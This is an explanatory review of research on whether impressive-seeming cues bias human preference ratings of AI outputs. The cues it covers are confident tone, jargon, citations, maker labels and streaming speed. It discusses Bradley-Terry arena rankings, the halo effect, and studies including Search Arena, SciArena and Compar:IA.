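# Whether impressive displays of skill bias human preference ratings of AI outputs

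## What preference ratings measure and how impressiveness could bias them

A preference rating is a person's judgement of an AI system's output, given either as a score for one output or as a choice between two. Companies and researchers collect these ratings from paid workers, volunteers and ordinary users (raters), and use them to rank AI models and train new ones. Both uses assume that ratings reflect output quality, meaning how well the output does what the rater asked for, including properties the rater cannot easily check, such as whether a program fails on unusual inputs.

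Impressiveness is how much skill, effort or capability an output or its presentation appears to show. It often accompanies quality, since a system that does a task well usually looks capable. But a rater may also perceive signs of skill, known as cues, that add nothing to the output, such as a technical term where a plain word would mean the same, or a label identifying the answer as the work of a company's newest model. If ratings rise with such cues while quality stays the same, rankings and training will favour systems that look capable over equally good systems that look plainer.

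A demonstration here is a display of capability to someone who then judges the output. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for an example of good behaviour that a model learns to copy, but that method, called imitation learning, is separate from rating bias.

### Scores, choices and what they are for

The simplest rating is a single score. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on computer-generated text, gives the examples of five-star scores for machine translations and good-or-bad verdicts on a reply. Such scores are easy to use, but raters disagree about what the scale means and often give the same score to outputs that differ only slightly in quality. Some developers therefore ask raters to score aspects such as fluency and relevance separately. This gives more detail, but only if raters who are impressed by an output's fluency don't also raise its relevance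 score.

Asking people to compare answers avoids the need for a shared scoring scale. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any request, and two anonymous language models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, chooses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until they can pick a winner. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison over scoring because they saw no way to get so many strangers to score by the same standard. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

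In a blind vote, raters choose between outputs without knowing which systems produced them. This hides the maker's reputation, and Chiang and colleagues also discard conversations in which a model or company name appears. Raters still see the answer's wording and layout.

Such votes measure preference. In *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of the French government voting site Compar:IA, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) state that such rankings do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes on models that search the web. They do not treat the winning answer as the correct one, because only the user knows what the user wanted. To check that people were not voting at random, they had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original user 68% of the time, compared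 with 50% expected by chance. Votes therefore carry some information that experts would recognise, but leave considerable room for taste and error. The check cannot detect a bias that experts and users share.

Developers use ratings to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Asking a person about every output during training would cost too much, so developers first train a reward model, a second model that predicts from the text which outputs people will prefer. They then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its outputs score well with the reward model or directly with raters. The reward model learns to predict whatever raters systematically favour, for good reasons or bad ones.

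### From votes to numbers

Most arenas turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving strengths from paired contests. Give model A the strength *a* and model B the strength *b*. The probability that a rater prefers A's output is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Two models of equal strength are each expected to win 50% of the votes between them. A lead of 1 raises the stronger model's share to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every strength leaves the predictions unchanged. A computer searches for the strengths that would make the votes people cast most probable. Leaderboards then stretch the scale for display. On the usual scale, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the votes between the two.

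This basic version attributes every win to the identity of the model. To find out whether some feature of the answers goes along with winning, analysts add a term:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + c × d)))

Here *d* is how much A's answer exceeds B's on the feature, such as length, and *c* is a coefficient estimated along with the strengths. If *c* is zero, the feature is unrelated to the votes after accounting for the strengths.

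Miroyan and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.29 for the number of claims in an answer that came with a supporting citation. If two models are equally strong and A's answer leads by one unit of this feature, the formula gives A a chance of winning of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.29)), or about 57%. A two-unit lead raises this to 64%, the same as a 100-point lead on the leaderboard scale. Each unit multiplies the odds of winning by exp(0.29), or 1.34, but it adds fewer percentage points when the models are unevenly matched. For example, one unit raises an 88% chance of winning to only about 91%.

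Each coefficient's unit is a scaled difference between the two answers, not one citation. Miroyan and colleagues follow the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, which divides the difference between the two answers' counts by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The method then normalises the result so that coefficients for different features are comparable. Zilinskas and colleagues instead use the plain difference, measured in standard deviations (a measure of typical spread), so their coefficients can't be compared directly with those from the other method.

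A feature's coefficient also depends on which other features are in the formula. When Zilinskas and colleagues entered bold type alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when they added headings, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when they also added length and several measures of language, using a slightly smaller set of votes. Long answers tend to have more bold type and more lists, so the coefficient of a feature entered alone includes some of the effects of the others. A 19% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to about 54%.

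The coefficient for a feature also varies, both across datasets and within them. For answer length, *RSI Arena* reports 0.169 in the first stage of its voting, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, and 0.394 in the second, compared with 0.249 on Chatbot Arena in 2024. In an otherwise even contest, those values correspond to win rates of 54%, 60% and 56%. In Miroyan and colleagues' data, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 when users wanted to look up a fact, which suggests that raters don't simply reward length.

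Reward models commonly use the same formula but give a strength to each output rather than to each language model. The reward model computes this number from the text of the request and the answer, and the difference between two such numbers determines the chance that a person prefers one answer over the other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds this use harder to justify than the use in arenas. In an arena, each language model meets many opponents and builds up a record, like a player in a sports league. When the "player" is a single answer to a single request, it is much less clear what the element of chance in its matches represents.

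### The halo effect

Impressiveness might cause a halo effect, in which a general impression or one striking trait influences the judgement of other traits. Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and character were more closely correlated than he believed the traits themselves could be.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that such correlations are only suggestive. Pleasant people might really be better looking on average, or raters might have separate standards for personality and looks that happen to favor the same people. The paper's example is a football player who likes hearty manners and brawn, and a drama student who likes wit and a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each rater's liking for the men will correlate with their rating of the men's looks, even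 though neither judgement influenced the other.

They tested this with 118 students at the University of Michigan. Each student watched a filmed interview of about seven minutes with a college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him play a warm teacher who respected his students and welcomed discussion, and half saw the same man play a cold and distrustful one. On an eight-point scale, students' liking for him averaged 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. The students also rated his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the warm version were about evenly split on his accent, but those who saw the cold version overwhelmingly found it irritating.

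The teacher might have smiled more in the warm role, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students. They rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in both versions. What he said, and the liking or dislike it produced, had changed how the students who heard him saw his appearance. The accent result is less certain, because a silent film cannot show whether he spoke differently in the two roles.

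The students did not know this had happened. When the researchers asked some of them whether liking or disliking the man had affected their other ratings, most said it had not. In another group, students who had seen the cold version said the reverse, that his looks, manners and accent had made them like him less. Most of those who denied that their liking had influenced their ratings kept denying it under further questioning, a few of them angrily.

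Nisbett and Wilson distinguish this strong effect, in which a general impression alters people's judgement of something they can perceive perfectly well, from a weaker one. In the weaker effect, people use the impression to guess at traits they know little about or to interpret a vague description. Both could occur in AI ratings. A rater who cannot read a computer program may guess from its tidy comments that it runs correctly, which is the weaker effect. A rater who has read every sentence of a short essay and scores it higher because a famous system wrote it would be showing the strong effect.

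Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment, by Landy and Sigall in 1974, that is closer to the rating of AI outputs because people judged a piece of work. Male students marked an essay higher when they believed its writer was an attractive woman rather than an unattractive one, and the difference was largest when the essay was poor. Nisbett and Wilson note that this was not quite a test of the halo effect, since the experimenters varied a single trait of the supposed writer and measured opinions of her work. Capability labels on AI outputs create a similar situation, because raters learn something about the maker before judging what it made. None of these studies concerned machines, and none varied how skilled anyone seemed. They establish that an impression of a person can affect other judgements, but how far impressions of skill affect ratings of AI outputs is a question for newer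 experiments.

### When the impression is evidence

A rater who lets a cue affect the score is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose a rater reads an answer and forms an impression of its quality, worth 1 on some scale. The impression is noisy because the rater was tired or did not know the subject well, so the rater averages it with the maker's reputation, which is 2 for a celebrated laboratory and 0 for an obscure one. The rater then gives the same text 1.5 when it is attributed to the celebrated laboratory and 0.5 when it is attributed to the obscure one.

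Averaging a rater's impression of an output with its maker's reputation can be the right way to estimate quality. If reputations are accurate, each maker's outputs vary around its reputation. If they also vary about as widely as the rater's impressions err, then under the usual bell-curve assumptions the average is the best available guess, with half the expected squared error of the impression alone. Someone deciding whether to rely on a program they can't test would be foolish to ignore who wrote it.

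The more clearly raters can judge an output for themselves, the less weight they should give the maker's reputation. If the variance of the rater's error is one ninth of the variance among a maker's outputs, reputation should get a weight of one tenth, and the scores become 1.1 and 0.9. A rater who can check everything should ignore the maker's name and give 1 both times. A gap between the scores is therefore better evidence of bias when checking is easy than the same gap is when checking is impossible.

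Averaging in the maker's reputation is an error when the rating is supposed to judge this output alone. A leaderboard is meant to show which maker does better work, and a rater who mixes in reputation repeats the old ranking as if it were new evidence. Recruiting more raters does not fix this, because their separate errors cancel out over a thousand ratings but the shared 1-point difference between the two names remains. If we treat the two scores as strengths in the Bradley-Terry formula, the celebrated laboratory would win 73% of the votes even though the texts are identical. A reward model would then be trained on two different ratings of the same text.

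Style is harder to separate from the output than a name or a label is. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation in answer to a reasoning problem, which makes the answer longer and may also make it better. Zilinskas and colleagues similarly note that longer answers in general may be more complete. A preference for long answers is thus partly a preference for quality, but one cannot tell from the votes alone how large that part is. This is also the main difficulty for leaderboards that use the feature term to subtract the influence of style.

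### Holding quality fixed

To test whether a cue affects ratings by itself, an experimenter can vary the cue while holding the output's quality fixed. For example, the experimenter can randomly assign raters to see the same text with either a flattering label or a plain one. Because both groups read the same text, the text cannot explain a difference between their ratings.

Arena votes do not meet this standard, however many there are. Including a strength term for each model controls for stable differences between models, so citations do not look valuable merely because a strong model tends to cite sources. But the quality of a model's answers still varies, and it may write a better answer when it finds many good sources. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, and Li and colleagues call theirs observational and look forward to randomised trials.

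Keeping quality fixed while varying a cue inside the text takes some care, because the cue itself can improve the answer. An accurate reference, for example, makes an answer better, at least for readers who follow it up. A fair test needs either an addition that looks skilled but adds no value, or an independent measure of quality to compare with the rating, such as whether the answer is true. Even then, the experimenter has to verify that nothing else changed, as Nisbett and Wilson did with their silent films.

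A positive result shows that the cue affects ratings, but admiration is only one possible reason. The rater may have drawn a sensible inference from the cue, as in the example of the two laboratories. A label may make people read more attentively and so notice real merits, or it may reveal what the experimenter hopes to find. Visible effort can raise a rating because people tend to value what seems to have taken work, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. Headings and bold type may make an answer easier to read, and a rater can reward that without thinking the system is clever.

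To tell these apart, experimenters would need to measure how skilled the system seemed to each rater, and vary that impression in several ways while keeping the output the same. If different cues that raised perceived skill equally also raised ratings equally, admiration would be a good explanation. Most experiments on AI outputs record only the rating. Adding a question about perceived skill would help, but a rater may credit the system with skill because they already like the answer, which would produce the same correlation. Asking raters directly what swayed them would be less useful, since Nisbett and Wilson's students confidently denied an influence that the experiment had just measured.

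## Answers that sound expert: confidence, jargon and citations

Even in a blind vote, an answer's wording can suggest that its author knows the subject. Raters can see a firm tone, technical vocabulary and references at a glance, but they need longer to check whether the facts are right and whether the references support them. Raters who skip the checking have to judge the answer by how it sounds, so they may miss more errors in answers that sound expert.

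### Confidence and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this early on in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They first examined what overall scores measure. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten types of error. Refusals of reasonable requests were associated with the largest drop in score. Factual errors and statements that misreported the request were associated with much smaller drops.

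The people checking for errors also had trouble judging each type of error separately. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to be false. Checkers still marked these answers as having more factual errors and more self-contradictions, even though their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a bad first impression affected the other judgements. Some checkers may instead have taken "incorrect" to mean wrong as a reply to the request.

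In the main experiment, the researchers varied the style of the answers by placing a hidden instruction before the request. One instruction told the model to write with authority, as if it knew the subject well, and another told it to be cautious and uncertain. A third asked for the long words and technical terms of an expert, and a fourth asked for short words suited to a child. A fifth set of answers had no style instruction. Five models produced 1,500 answers in all. One group of crowd raters scored their quality, another checked them for errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended.

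A change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes. The researchers therefore checked a subset of 300 answers themselves, to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

| Style instruction | Crowd raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
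| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones, but crowd raters marked errors less than a third as often in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones. The researchers also found more statements that misreported the request in authoritative answers (19.3%, compared with 14.6% for cautious ones), while crowd raters marked fewer (2.6%, compared with 8.5%).

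The researchers' figures are rough. If they divided the 300 answers evenly among the five styles, each percentage rests on about 60 answers, and a single answer changes it by nearly two points. The researchers also rated the answers themselves, having designed the study and knowing what they expected to find, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. But a few disputed answers could not account for the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

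Complex language, by contrast, did not make crowd raters miss more factual errors. They marked errors about equally often in simple and complex answers, and the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones. Raters missed most of the errors in both.

Overall quality scores correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Hosking and colleagues note that this could mean people prefer assertive answers or that they perceive good answers as assertive. Raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, which makes the second explanation more plausible because good answers are usually persuasive.

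Low scores for cautious answers are no easier to interpret, because the instruction to be cautious also made the answers less useful. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it did not know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. Comparing the errors that raters marked with the actual errors avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of bias. This comparison links a confident tone to missed errors. It does not show whether admiration is the reason, because nobody asked the raters how skilled the model seemed.

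Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on human ratings makes models more assertive. At a given quality score, raters found Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, the most assertive model and Cohere's Command 52B the least. Cohere had also used preference ratings but, unlike Meta, had not collected new ratings of the model's own outputs during training. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways, and a proper test would train one starting model both ways. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

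### Fluent answers with planted mistakes

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted mistakes in the answers instead of relying on the models' own, as Hosking and colleagues had. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions each and edited the results by hand. Some versions were correct, and some contained factual errors. Others were accurate but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind of answer came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. For a question about coping with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

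Then 377 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, chose between pairs of answers. So did 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which use the same scale as most arena leaderboards and here start from 1,000.

When crowd workers judged, long correct answers scored 1,091. Correct answers half as long scored 121 points lower, while long answers filled with major factual errors scored only 66 points lower. The answers with major errors even scored slightly higher than accurate ones with bad grammar, at 1,025 to 1,015. When experts judged, halving the length lowered the score by 133 points, and major errors lowered it by 270. On this scale, a correct answer would be expected to win about 59% of the time against one with major errors if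 crowd workers judged, and about 83% if experts did, counting a tie as half a win.

Even the experts lowered an answer's rating by only 25 points for a single minor error, such as an invented name or a wrong number. Their ratings are also less precise than the crowd's, because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons and some versions appeared in as few as 28 of those. On the comparisons that both groups judged, their choices agreed barely more than would be expected by chance, with an agreement score of 0.08 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

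Careless reading, and not only polished prose, may explain the crowd workers' ratings. A reader can doubt that ten cups of coffee are good for stress without looking anything up. Yet the workers often declared ties and barely distinguished any of the versions, which suggests that many of them read carelessly. Asking them to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language brought no significant improvement. They did penalise short answers more than badly wrong ones, but a careless reader can see that an answer is short without taking in what it claims.

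### Jargon and vagueness

Later work controls the content of the answers more tightly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. To study jargon, they had a language model rewrite an answer in needlessly technical terms, then rewrite that version to remove the jargon. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. In their example, the plain version says that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

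They did the same for vagueness, length, list formatting and agreement with the user's opinions. A vague answer makes many broad claims instead of a few precise ones, and can look comprehensive while giving the reader little to check. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models.

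Reward models chose the jargon-filled and vague versions much more often than people did, and for both features they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, having more of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. People thus tended slightly to reject the exaggerated versions, but this average does not show how much they disliked jargon in particular.

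Human preferences look slightly different in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train these reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. The answers were not matched for content, and models that know the subject may use technical terms more often. That would fit with Hosking and colleagues' finding that complex answers contained fewer errors.

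Side-by-side rewriting may also make empty jargon unusually easy to recognise, because a rater who sees the plain sentence next to the technical one can tell that the long words add nothing. In an arena, two models usually make different points, so the rater has no plain version to compare. The controlled pairs therefore show that people do not favour jargon when they can tell it is empty, but they do not show whether people favour it when its emptiness is harder to recognise.

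A text can seem professional without sounding certain. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) showed 99 American adults pairs of articles rebutting the same false claim, one written by professional fact-checkers and the other by a language model. The two were similar in length, and the readers did not know that AI was involved. About 62% preferred the model's articles for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness, citing the neutral tone and professional appearance among their reasons. Yet in a software analysis of the whole collection, the models' articles scored lower than the fact-checkers' on expressed certainty and use of evidence.

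Such reasons may be no more reliable than those that Nisbett and Wilson's students gave, and the models' articles may have been easier to follow. The software's scores are doubtful too, because it scored each article by its highest-scoring paragraph. In the whole collection, the fact-checkers' articles averaged 765 words and the models' 335, so the fact-checkers' articles had more chances of a high score. Still, the result is a reason not to equate sounding expert with sounding sure. Readers may expect a measured tone from a professional, whereas Hosking and colleagues' cautious answers came from models told to act unfamiliar with the topic.

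### Citations that support nothing

Citations offer a cleaner test than tone or vocabulary because an irrelevant citation looks the same on the page as a supporting one but doesn't help the reader verify the claim. If raters reward both kinds equally, they are probably responding to the presence of a reference and not to what it supports.

Miroyan and colleagues found that Search Arena users, who vote on answers from models that search the web, favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with more supporting ones. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to, then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient was 0.27 for irrelevant citations and 0.29 for supporting ones. The coefficient for contradicting citations was not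 statistically significant, so the votes do not show whether users punish or overlook them.

Several things could make the two coefficients look more alike than users' reactions were. The "irrelevant" group included citations to pages that were loosely related to the claim or supported slightly less than it said, and a reader could find such pages useful. The language model must have put some citations in the wrong group, which would blur any difference between the groups. And since each system in this arena did its own searching, a wider search could have produced both more citations of every kind and a better answer.

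Users' preferences also varied with the type of source cited. With the number of citations held constant, answers that linked to technology sites such as Stack Overflow won slightly more often, and those that linked to Wikipedia won slightly less often. Miroyan and colleagues looked at losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found articles that were too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent sport. At least some users seem to have noticed whether a source suited their request, even if they did not check individual claims against it.

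Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern on SciArena, a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Its raters, unlike the public, appear to have told good citations from bad ones. They were 102 recruited researchers and other members of the research community, who together cast more than 20,000 votes. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, which corresponds to a 54% win rate in an otherwise even contest. Citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim had a coefficient of −0.154, which corresponds to a 46% win rate. The number of citations mattered little, with a coefficient of 0.039 compared with 0.209 in Search Arena.

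Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked more closely at what such raters like. They reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a set of research questions with ratings by 31 PhD-level annotators. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

diversity = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

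where *p* is the share of an answer's citations that go to one source, and the sum runs over all its sources. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0. One that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and so does one that cites four papers twice each.

In the SciArena votes, a lead of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same lead in number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. In ResearchQA, the diversity lead raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points and the citation lead lowered it by 6.5. The preference for fewer citations makes sense because, when two answers are equally diverse, the one with more citations generally cites the same papers repeatedly, which clutters the text without giving the reader anything new to consult.

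This probably also explains why Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient for the number of citations in largely the same votes. Answers with more citations tend to cite more distinct papers, so the coefficient includes the effect of diversity when diversity isn't measured separately. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Hou and colleagues also left out ties and adjusted for how much of an answer's content was missing from the other answer.

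In ResearchQA, Hou and colleagues also found that raters penalised mismatched citations. A mismatch is a citation number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry in the list with no number in the text. Having one standard deviation more mismatches than the competing answer lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Raters can see mismatches without opening a paper, so the penalty shows that they paid attention to the references but does not establish that anyone checked the claims against them.

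Another weakness of the ResearchQA results is that all 169 comparisons were between the same two models, and the analysis has no separate term for which model wrote an answer. If one model tended to cite more varied sources, and raters liked its answers for some other reason, their preference would look like an effect of source diversity.

### Is it expertise?

The obvious explanation for the difference between the arenas is that researchers know enough to spot a bad citation. Someone who has read the cited paper, or others like it, can often tell that it does not support the claim. But this knowledge is narrow. When three of SciArena's creators reviewed 150 votes from the research community, they could not judge 17 because the subject was unfamiliar. When Zhao and colleagues matched raters by field, two raters agreed on 82% of comparisons, while experts in Search Arena agreed with the original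 users on 68%. The two studies handled ties differently, but the gap is what one would expect if specialists shared a clearer standard.

The researchers also had a different task. Someone who asks what is known about large RNA molecules wants to find the right papers, so a citation to the wrong one defeats the purpose. Search Arena's users asked for recommendations, explanations and creative writing as well as facts, and many could use an answer without following its links. The same researchers might ignore the references when choosing a restaurant, and members of the public might check them when reading about their own illness, but no one put the same questions to both groups to find out.

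Raters' willingness to check an answer may matter as much as their knowledge. Zhao and colleagues gave the researchers they recruited an hour of training before voting began, whereas anyone could vote in Search Arena. Hou and colleagues note that raters in SciArena and ResearchQA had access to the cited sources, but none of these analyses includes a measure of whether a rater opened a source.

The two sites also prepared answers differently. SciArena removed formatting such as bold type and bullet points, and it gave both models the same extracts from papers, so a longer reference list could not result from a better search. Search Arena users had a sensible reason to favour answers with many citations, because there a longer list could result from a better search. Some of the public's apparent carelessness may therefore come from how the systems worked.

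The negative categories also differ, because Miroyan and colleagues separated irrelevant citations from contradicting ones, while Zhao and colleagues combined them. The combined coefficient could be negative because researchers strongly disliked contradicting citations, even if they cared little about irrelevant ones. In that case, researchers and the public might treat irrelevant citations more similarly than the difference between −0.154 and 0.27 suggests.

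Wu and Aji's experiment avoids most of these problems, because crowd workers and experts judged the same answers under the same instructions. The experts penalized major factual errors much more than the crowd workers did. But they had degrees rather than special knowledge of the questions, which Wu and Aji chose to be understandable to the general public. The experts also spent about two minutes on each comparison, whereas the website only required crowd workers to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. The experts' better results may therefore come more from care than from expertise. If so, paying ordinary raters to take their time might provide much of the benefit of hiring specialists.

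Expertise also doesn't protect against every superficial preference. Among the PhD-level raters in ResearchQA, being one standard deviation longer than its rival raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points, more than any citation feature did. Hou and colleagues found no reliable effect of length in the SciArena votes. A general preference for one of the two ResearchQA models could again explain part of the difference, but it is hard to attribute SciArena's more careful votes to academic training alone when ResearchQA's raters had such training too.

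Specialists may also respond to different signs of skill. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, which led their ranking, and listed precise professional terminology among its strengths. A technical term can show a researcher which of several methods is meant, so researchers who prefer answers with such terms are partly responding to quality. A lay reader may infer from the same term only that the writer seems to know the field.

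Lay raters can also judge some things better than experts. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied chatbots' advice for people whose partners use technology to monitor or harass them. The researchers assessed the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, and judged 81% to be ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete. They then asked 114 survivors of such abuse whether they could act on the advice. Some found it overwhelmingly long or hard to follow, and some pointed out that a suggested step might provoke the abuser. A long technical answer that impresses someone comparing chatbots may still deter someone who has to follow it.

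To isolate the effect of raters' expertise, an experimenter would have to give specialists and non-specialists the same answers and vary the citations at random. Hou and colleagues ran a similar experiment with four language models as judges. They took one answer from each ResearchQA pair and altered only its reference list. Giving the references wrong years or scrambling their titles reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that the links no longer led to the papers named, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. The models could not open the links, but human raters can. Those who never click would see nothing wrong, so the same alteration would show which raters check the sources.

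## Watching the answer being produced: streaming, waiting and visible effort

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying the text piece by piece as the model writes it, so a rater sees how long the system takes to start and how fast it writes before judging the result. These cues can suggest skill or effort. They allow a cleaner test than jargon or citations do, because researchers can vary them without changing the text that raters judge.

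Instant delivery could raise or lower an answer's ratings. It may make the system look more capable. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that the designers of the French voting site Compar:IA thought visitors might find faster answers more fluent or reliable. But an instant answer also seems to have taken no work, so raters who follow the effort heuristic should score it lower.

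### Effort as a sign of quality

Kruger and colleagues (2004) named the "effort heuristic" in *The Effort Heuristic*. They asked people to judge a poem, some paintings, and medieval arms and armour, and varied how much work each seemed to have taken. People rated a poem or painting more highly when they believed it had taken longer to make.

The finding has only partly held up. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the first two experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. They confirmed the result for paintings but not for the poem, and a revised poem experiment with new participants gave mixed results. The effect may also depend on the kind of work. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had undergraduates rate drawings that showed everyday creativity rather than professional skill. They report an "effort-derogation effect", a name that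 suggests effort can also count against a piece of work.

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) tested whether people value a computer's work more when they can watch it. They built an imitation travel website and had 266 people search for the same trip. Some got their results at once. Others waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a plain progress bar or the same bar with a running display of the sites being searched and the fares found. Everyone received the same list of flights. People then answered four questions about the service, such as whether it was high quality and what they would pay for it. Those who had seen the work gave the service an average of 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who had seen only the bar. In both groups, scores tended to fall as the wait grew longer.

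In a second experiment, 118 people used two rival sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it displayed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% preferred it after the same waits. Each of the four groups had only about 30 people, so 62% is not clearly different from an even split, but the effect of displaying the work is much more certain.

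Buell and Norton argue that people who see a service working for them feel they owe it something in return, which is closer to gratitude than to admiration for its skill. Their participants also judged the service rather than the flights it found, whereas a rater in an arena is supposed to judge the answer itself.

### A lottery between new and stored answers

Chen and colleagues found an accidental test of this on Compar:IA. In March 2026, the site began storing models' first answers to save money. When a visitor typed a request that a model had recently answered for someone else, the server randomly either replayed a stored answer or had the model write a new one, which the visitor watched appear.

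The developers meant replays to look like ordinary streaming, with short pauses between pieces of text. But the server cut each pause short whenever the other model produced text. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers to the same set of requests. A replay filled its side of the screen almost at once, usually while the other answer was still streaming.

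The site's public data show which answers were replays, but not which of the new answers had also been eligible for the draw. Chen and colleagues worked this out from the conversation logs, using the site's own rule for matching requests. They found 11,699 eligible answers between 16 March and 18 May, of which 65% were replays. For the same model and request, replays were about 1% longer than new answers, and the visitors who received them had no more or less experience of the site. These results are consistent with a fair draw.

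The estimating equation predicts whether the left-hand answer won a decisive vote, one in which the visitor chose a winner instead of a tie. Its main term is 1 if only the left answer was replayed, −1 if only the right one was, and 0 if both or neither were. The coefficient on this term is the change in an answer's chance of winning when the site replays it. Other terms adjust for the request, the pair of models, and the combination of week and which of the two answers had been eligible. The share of replays rose from 42% to 74% in early April, so without adjusting for the week, the estimated effect of replaying could include the effect of some other change on the site.

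Replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 17 to 34. In an otherwise even contest, the replay would win about 24% of decisive votes, as if it faced a model rated about 200 points higher on the usual leaderboard scale. The raw votes were similar, with replays winning 22% of their 474 decisive contests against new answers.

These figures leave out ties, which made up more than a third of the votes. When the researchers counted a tie as half a win, the loss shrank to 15.9 points, which better describes the effect on all voters. Visitors were about equally likely to vote with or without a replay, so the result does not seem to come from a change in who voted.

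### The same words, judged differently

Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when a visitor watched them stream and when the site later replayed them to someone else. On average, the same text won 57% of these votes when streamed and 29% when replayed.

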